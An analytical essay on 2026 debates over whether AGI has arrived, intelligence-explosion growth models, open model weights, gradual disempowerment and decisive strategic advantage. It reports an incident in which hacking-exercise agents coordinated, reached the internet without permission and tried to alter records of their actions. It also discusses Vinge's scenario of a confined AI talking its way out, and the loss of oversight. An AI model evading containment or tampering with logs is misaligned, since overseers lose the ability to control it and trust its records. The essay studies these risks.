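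The bet between Marcus and Brundage has better rules for judging than Metaculus does. Both men have to agree on the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A company may adapt its system to a task, but only at modest cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may also count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, so a lack of commercial interest can't decide the bet.

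Some tasks leave more to the judges' taste than others. Marcus and Brundage made the proof task more precise after a mathematician raised concerns. A system has to convert proofs from 20 papers and get all 20 right. The papers come from different areas of mathematics and rely on results already in computer-readable libraries. Nobody can define an Oscar-calibre screenplay as precisely, so the judges could disagree about whether one qualifies.

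### The exchange in Nature

Others announced a verdict without waiting for an agreed test. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that the evidence is clear in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature*. Briefly's article of the same title quotes some of that evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Language models had also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

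This is good evidence of breadth, but the Turing test result depends heavily on how the test was set up. The conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus's harder question requires two-hour conversations, with judges told to ask difficult questions that favour the human, so a model could pass one version and fail the other.

*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success". The criticism is fair when a sceptic never says what would count as success. It doesn't apply to Marcus's bet with Brundage, because Marcus committed himself three years ahead to tasks that would count against him if AI could do them.

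A published reply objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. It called the comparison lopsided because the concept of intelligence comes from studying people, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. But we can know how a model produces its answers without knowing which problems it can solve. The reply has a stronger point about inference, because a good result on an exam or psychological test is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

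### September 2026

By September other people had dated AGI to earlier events. The engineer Scott Shambaugh chose 16 January. Shambaugh's *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026* reports that Claude Code took 50 minutes that day to fix a software bug that nobody had been able to fix for 15 years. *AGI is Here*, a post from February, chose the release of two models that month. It used criteria that its author would have given in 2018, including the flexibility to attempt most human tasks, but conceded that the flexibility criterion was open to debate.

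OpenAI's announcement attracted the most attention. At the briefing on Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people looking back might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, and he emphasised the model's ability to operate a computer. Fried's headline gave the message as "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

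Nobody had agreed beforehand that operating a computer well would be the deciding ability, and the scores don't show a clear threshold at Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model well ahead of earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on two broad tests. Astra scored 61.2 to Fable 5.1's 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Someone who judged by those two tests would have had a better reason to announce AGI before Astra came out.

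Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The challenge is useful because people can check it, but a few trivial failures would matter only under a strict definition. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require AGI to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, not all.

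Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what. She doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her questions are good, but without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

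On 10 September the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that nobody had tried some of the proposed tests on Astra. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

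The society also warned against crediting one model with another's achievements. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found it. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

Fixing criteria in advance helps only if they measure AGI. The consultancy Forrester had already defined four stages of AGI and forecast that the first, "competent" AGI, would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* announced that this stage was arriving with Astra. But the stage requires a system only to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is closer to the usual description of narrow AI.

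*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and proposed a much harder test for recognising it, the "Einstein Test". In one version, researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity.

### Why disagreement grows near the goal

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, says the arguments are getting worse as AI improves because people heading for a vaguely described destination disagree more about where it is as they get closer. For example, drivers leaving Edinburgh for London all take the same road south and have no reason to discuss what "London" means. At the ring road, one says they have arrived, while another wants to go on for fifteen miles to Trafalgar Square.

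The same thing happens with dates. Suppose AI meets a loose definition of AGI in 2023 and a strict one in 2033. In 1990, two people using those definitions would have predicted AGI in 33 and 43 years, and both would have said it was a long way off. In 2026, one says it arrived three years ago and the other says it is seven years away, even though they may agree completely about what current models can do.

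Irving's explanation accounts for much of the disagreement in 2026, but people also disagree about facts, such as whether high scores reflect learning or preparation for the test. Better experiments can settle those factual disputes, but not which definition to use.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would never agree on a sign that AGI was close. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and they don't want to look foolish. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm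 works mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was close but no signal that everyone would accept, because people could always dispute what each sign meant. He also thought that experts would be poor guides, since even inventors have misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a high score on Winograd schemas. This soon became one of Metaculus's requirements for weak AGI, and leading models now achieve it easily.

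Events have supported his main prediction. ARC-AGI-3 was probably the best candidate for an alarm, since its designers had published a numerical score and cited the gap between people and models as proof that AGI had not arrived. When Astra closed that gap, the designers declined to call it AGI, for sound reasons. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their clause before anyone could use it, and Metaculus's forecasters still don't expect AGI until 2030. If AGI arrived in 2026, there was no agreed alarm. People could still agree on one if AGI is yet to come, but the record so far gives little reason to expect that.

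His picture of people sitting quietly in the smoke has held up less well. Many experts no longer think AGI is decades away, and some of the most powerful people in the industry say it is here. People also found it acceptable to express alarm without first agreeing about AGI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The difficulty in 2026 is that many people are sounding alarms about different events.

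A criterion narrower than AGI can work better as a warning. Before OpenAI released Astra, its safety rules already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It then strengthened its safeguards and made the public version refuse advanced requests, such as writing a program to exploit a security flaw. Nobody had to decide whether Astra was an AGI. But OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it to its own product and chose the response, so outsiders still had to trust the company that wanted to sell the model.

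## Whether self-improvement would make AGI irreversible

AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, but its skill at chess didn't help it write a better learning algorithm or design a faster chip, so people still had to build its successor. A machine that can learn unfamiliar subjects could learn AI research, and then each improvement might help it make the next one. This is the main reason people connect a point of no return with general learning rather than with skill at games.

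AGI and self-improvement don't necessarily go together. AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it only has to match the median adult, who couldn't design a language model, so it could start a process of self-improvement only if it learned research skills that most people never acquire. A system could also be excellent at AI research without being general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider AI that keeps getting better at improving algorithms but hardly improves at other work.

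### Good's argument

Good (1965) made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

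The first step of Good's argument is sound, because a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines. It could probably make at least one improvement, since less intelligent designers managed to build it. But an explosion requires much more than one improvement. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument implies the process can repeat, with each machine building a better one. The easiest improvements usually come first, and if later ones get harder faster than the machines get smarter, progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" for this reason.

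Good's argument also starts from a machine far above human level, so he needed to explain how AGI would lead to one. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with an ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), shows why he expected the last step to add relatively little to the cost. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but creatures had human form for only about the last million. Good therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one.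 He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

This argument doesn't show that the explosion would be irreversible. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could presumably ask a docile machine to help them change course. Anyone who claims that the explosion would be a point of no return has to explain why the machine would not be that docile.

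### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that Good had overlooked the most disturbing consequence of building an ultraintelligent machine, which is that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can predict what will happen once minds much greater than ours exist. He describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because they couldn't imagine what such minds would do. That may be true, but people can sometimes stop a change they can't predict.

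Vinge argued separately that the change would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control". If people locked up a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do, a year of its thinking would take about 32 seconds, so within minutes it would have had years to come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. People could build strict rules into the machine instead, but Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. He also thought competition would defeat any ban, because whoever obeyed it would only let someone else get there first.

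These arguments bear on irreversibility, but they are weaker than Vinge's confident tone suggests. Thinking time doesn't help a confined AI that lacks the necessary information or any means of acting on it. The competition argument shows that a ban would be hard to enforce, not that it would be impossible. Vinge believed that people could still choose the initial conditions, as someone who triggers an avalanche might choose where to start it.

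### From Bostrom's equation to a model of growth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the missing premise in Good's argument explicit in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, and if recalcitrance rises faster, progress slows. Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months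 or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. But the equation has no unit for intelligence, so nobody can calculate which to expect.

Economists use a similar equation that they can compare with data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* traces it to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of software, measured, for example, by how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing. *L* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. *λ* determines how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, but *λ* is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, *L*^*λ* is the optimisation power and *A*^*β* is the recalcitrance, although this equation describes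 percentage growth.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Choosing units so that *L* = *A* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when *λ* is 0.6, and about 7% more when *λ* is 0.4.

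If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take about 7.5 years in the first case and 14 years in the second. The next doubling then takes six months in the first case and two years in the second. Progress speeds up if *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

Progress could be very fast for a while even if the ratio is below 1, because handing research over to AI would suddenly increase *L*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, each taking up to eight hours, an AI agent used about 500,000 tokens per task. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if AI reached expert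 level without needing more computing per task, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. If these AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, *L* would rise 10,000-fold. With *λ* at 0.4, growth would immediately become about 40 times faster, then start to slow down.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the speed of progress just after automation and any later acceleration as separate questions.

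### Current estimates and the need for computing power

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the best recent estimates of *λ*/*β*. Its central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Averaging across the areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

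A *λ* of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate. But the result doesn't depend heavily on this. With *λ* at 1 and the same ratio, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The uncertainty in the ratio matters more. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, where progress would slow down. Epoch AI had better data for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record the effect of each change, and estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just below 1, but too uncertain to rule out a value above 1.

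A more serious objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments use scarce computing power. Twenty million AI researchers could produce a huge number of ideas but have to wait for chips to test them. The historical estimates come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than from more chips.

Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for this could cut the returns about threefold, to below 1. To see why, suppose research effort depends on both inputs like this:

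effort = computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If computing stays fixed, 10,000 times as much labour produces only about 21.5 times as much effort. With *λ* at 0.4, growth is then 3.4 times faster instead of 40 times faster.

Even this formula lets a company make up for a shortage of chips by adding enough researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) also considers a case in which, beyond some point, extra researchers add almost nothing. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. The history of research gives little reason to expect that.

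How much computing power limits self-improvement depends largely on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little computing power; otherwise, the experiments have to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Progress could also stall for lack of data or because of a few tasks that AI can't do. METR discussed such limits in July 2026 but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

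### What companies measured in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than a count of finished projects would be.

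OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Spending also rose. The median researcher was using about $600 of AI a day by late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced, and in November OpenAI gave a figure of $2,400 at list prices. Higher spending shows that researchers are using more AI, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

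Research speeds up only modestly when AI does a quarter of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other 74%, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. At 90% the factor would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100. AI also helps people with their share of the work, so the real gain may be larger, but the calculation shows why companies can automate a lot of research before it accelerates dramatically.

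That may be what happened at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

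The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to contradict that report. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because people use the term differently. As METR notes, some mean any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others require the process to be fully autonomous or to make progress faster and faster. AI could have contributed a lot to new Gemini models without producing such acceleration.

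The strongest sign of an acceleration is a record OpenAI published in November of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing, would suggest a slowdown. But the record covers one company and one kind of text, and it doesn't show whether the improvement came from AIs doing research, human ideas or more computing. The speedup could also happen once and then level off. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner.

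Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. They calculate that each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. On these figures, the feedback is substantial but not yet self-sustaining. They think it has been getting stronger, so the 9% estimate could soon be out of date.

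### Whether generality arrives all at once

These models assume that AI gets better at research gradually. Some people who worry about AI risk think instead that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. They think a system that has it can invent new concepts and build on them to work out whole fields for itself, while one that lacks it needs training examples or trial and error to adapt to a new field. Vinge imagined its arrival surprising researchers who had been "just tweaking some parameters".

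One argument for this view comes from comparing people with animals. If minds were only collections of specialised skills, we might expect some animals to solve problems in ways that people could never understand. But people seem able to work out how any animal does what it does, which suggests they have a general ability that animals lack.

If generality arrived suddenly, people might have little warning. A weak general intelligence could look just like a very capable ordinary model, so its developers would keep training it. By the time anyone noticed the difference, it might already be far more capable than people, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from mistakes with a weaker version.

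Human beings have general intelligence, and hardly any of them could take over the world. A machine could therefore cross the threshold for general intelligence at or below human level and stay there long enough for people to study it. Defenders of the sudden view answer that developers would add more computing power before they realised what they had, but this risk is a reason to add computing power slowly and test the system at each step.

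A system's abilities can also change suddenly without a sudden change inside it. When many things have to go right at once, as in the freelance projects, gradual gains in each component can produce a sudden rise in finished work. Developers can anticipate this rise by measuring the components separately.

Researchers could test for generality by removing a scientific field, such as computational complexity theory, from a model's training data and seeing whether the model reinvents it. Choosing the right field is hard because a model might rediscover something small just by combining two known ideas, while a large discovery would be beyond most people, so a system that made one might already be dangerous. Hassabis's Einstein Test has the second problem because it requires a large discovery.

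The 2026 results fit gradual improvement better than a sharp threshold. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index and in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose extremely fast, but in several steps rather than one jump. A sharp threshold could still lie ahead, but the progress so far can be explained without one.

### When fast improvement would also be irreversible

Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose this takes a government six months. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, it becomes about 2.5 times better while the government prepares. If progress is ten times as fast, the software becomes about 10,000 times better, and the response may no longer suit the systems that exist by then.

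But a late response may still work. If the improved system runs only on computers its owners control, they can switch it off and return to an older model. Fast improvement is irreversible only if something happens during the delay that people can't undo.

The system might, for example, help someone create something harmful that spreads by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Faster design therefore does more to spread viruses than to protect people from them. Fast improvement could also give one company or government a decisive lead over everyone who might restrain it.

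As AI takes over research, people could also lose the ability to check what it is doing, because fewer of them practise the skills needed to find its mistakes. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could pass those goals on to its successors. Going back to an older model would help only if the developers knew which generation had gone wrong first. If each generation lasted a few weeks, they might not find out until several generations later.

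The Hugging Face incident in July shows how control can fail without an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to complete hacking exercises separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, worked together, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of their actions. Outside investigators could examine the agents' behaviour afterwards. Such an investigation would be much harder if far more capable systems had replaced the agents before it finished.

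How much time people have depends partly on what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one improvement to the next. He describes an early model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which is very unlikely for real machines. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new training run of that length, there would be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could never become infinite.

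A minimum generation time gives people regular chances to stop, since they can test each new model before letting it build the next. But four tests a year may not be enough. If each generation is a huge improvement on the last, people never get to learn from the systems in between. Some improvements also don't need a new training run. Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* estimates that AI systems could build better tools for themselves in days or weeks, while new hardware takes years.

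People can deliberately slow the self-improvement loop. Ord suggests capping monthly capability gains and requiring pauses at certain levels, and Chan and colleagues suggest requiring safety measures before development continues. Such rules would have to be ready before an intelligence explosion began, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. They would also have to cover every company and country able to run the process, or Vinge's argument about competition would apply.

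Self-improvement could also make it easier to correct mistakes. AI systems that speed up AI research could speed up safety research too, and if they stayed as docile as Good hoped, they might find errors that people had missed. So although an intelligence explosion is a reason to expect that a failure of control would be harder to reverse, it doesn't show that control will fail.

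## Copying, dependence and entrenched power

People could lose the ability to undo the changes AI makes even without an intelligence explosion. Developers already take one irreversible step when they publish a model's weights, the files that hold its parameters. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

### Publishing a model's weights

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Moonshot could remove the files from Hugging Face, but it couldn't delete the copies other people had downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points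 out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also calls the sharing of weights irreversible.

Moonshot also gave up most of its control over how people use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. With published weights, users can train away the safeguards and pass on the altered model, and a fix reaches only people who install it. Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights and said it had reduced the model's hacking skills.

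The model is cheap to store but expensive to run, because all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in fast memory. Only about 104 billion are active for any one token, but the next token may need different ones. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as Kimi's website explains, and has the same number of parameters. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of software for running models, K3 barely fits in a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. It needs more chips if they are older, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* describes a setup with 32 H200s. If a B300 cost $6 an hour to rent, eight would cost about $420,000 a year but only $1,150 for a day. The expense therefore limits how long someone can run the model, and how many copies, more than whether they can use it at all.

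Even Moonshot lacked enough computers to meet demand for K3, so it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to supply the missing capacity. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so people can run the model without NVIDIA chips.

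Published models also become outdated. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. But a model doesn't lose abilities as it ages, so whether its age makes it safer depends on what people use it for. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model for hacking performs about as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier. Defenders can use that time to find and repair the software flaws an open model could exploit. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains just as dangerous until vaccines and other defences improve.

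### Technologies that people gave up

People can stop using a technology even if they can't erase the knowledge of how to make it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, but countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. When emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The ozone layer is recovering, although the hole over Antarctica will probably last into the 2060s.

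Biological weapons are a less comforting example. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest such programme in history. Even so, no government today admits to having biological weapons, and few seem to have wanted them enough to break the ban.

CFCs and germ weapons were easier to give up than AI would be. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and germs are unreliable weapons, especially for a country that already has nuclear ones. A government that gave up advanced AI would lose something useful in almost every industry and in war. But large models, like CFCs, depend on equipment that only a few companies can make. Governments could restrict chips and large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a hard drive. These restrictions would work less well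 if developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models.

Governments could also ban the publication of model weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped later American releases but could not have recalled weights already published.

This kind of irreversibility doesn't require AGI, since a company could publish a narrow model that designs viruses just as easily as a general one. Nor does it necessarily stop people from steering. Tse and colleagues note that open weights spread the ability to develop, study and govern AI beyond a few powerful companies and countries. (One of the organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open models itself.)

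### When institutions no longer need people

Societies often find it hard to give up a technology they have come to depend on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that institutions will also stop depending on people. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think it may matter more that these institutions can't function without people.

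For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Farmers and shippers supply coffee because people with wages will buy it. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need pushed states to provide schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. A general strike could bankrupt it. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, the same strike threatens only the remaining 5%, and the government can ignore it. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, the government no longer has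 to worry that police officers and soldiers will side with the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas to organisms that compete to spread. A harmful ideology can spread for a while, but it has needed living people to pass it on, and communities it ruined tended to lose out to others. If AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could keep spreading even while it destroyed the people who believed in it.

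Dependence on AI can become hard to reverse even if no AI wants power and there is no sudden jump in ability. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Students stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to go back to human workers later. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising against rules that would stop them.

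People might not notice the danger in time to do something about it. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. The economy could keep growing throughout. In their milder scenario, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

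One objection is that voters could resist. They would still have their usual power when automation began, and they could use it to tax AI profits, give everyone shares in AI companies or reserve certain decisions for people. Retired people keep their political influence without working, and Norway has remained a democracy despite oil wealth that a small part of its workforce produces. But retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Many other oil states, whose rulers never depended as much on taxing their citizens, have given those citizens little say in government.

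*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because if millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, the unrest might stop the process long before they lost all their leverage. A slow change with rising wages is more dangerous in this respect because it gives people less reason to resist.

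Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people's leverage would shrink, but not that people would lose it all before securing their position in some other way. The outcome depends largely on whether legal rights and ownership can keep protecting people whom the economy and the army no longer need. There is little historical evidence about this because every past government has needed a great many people.

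Gradual disempowerment requires AI to do nearly all the work that people do, including physical work, but thousands of narrow systems could do that work between them. AGI would make this easier because a company could give one system many different jobs instead of waiting for a separate program for each.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Power could also pass to a small group of people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder might be a company, a government or an AI system. If one gained such a lead, everyone else would lose the power to change society's direction, even if the holder could still change it at will.

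The leader would first need to be far enough ahead. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, a lead of 93 days (the gap between K3.1 Pro and the closed models in early December) makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as good. An advantage that small is very unlikely to be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would make the software about 110 times as good. Without an intelligence explosion, the leader would therefore need a much longer lead or some other great advantage, such as control of most of the world's advanced chips.

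The leader would also have to act before others caught up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it didn't use those four years to stop the Soviet programme. That might have meant fighting a huge army soon after the Second World War. The leader in AI would need a way to stop its rivals whose consequences it was willing to accept, and would have to prevent spies and departing employees from passing on what it knew.

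Rivals are the main reason to doubt that one actor could take permanent control. By Raschka's measure, several leading open models were two to six months behind the best closed ones when their weights came out. However, Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Actors with the same weights can also differ in power, because one with a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies.

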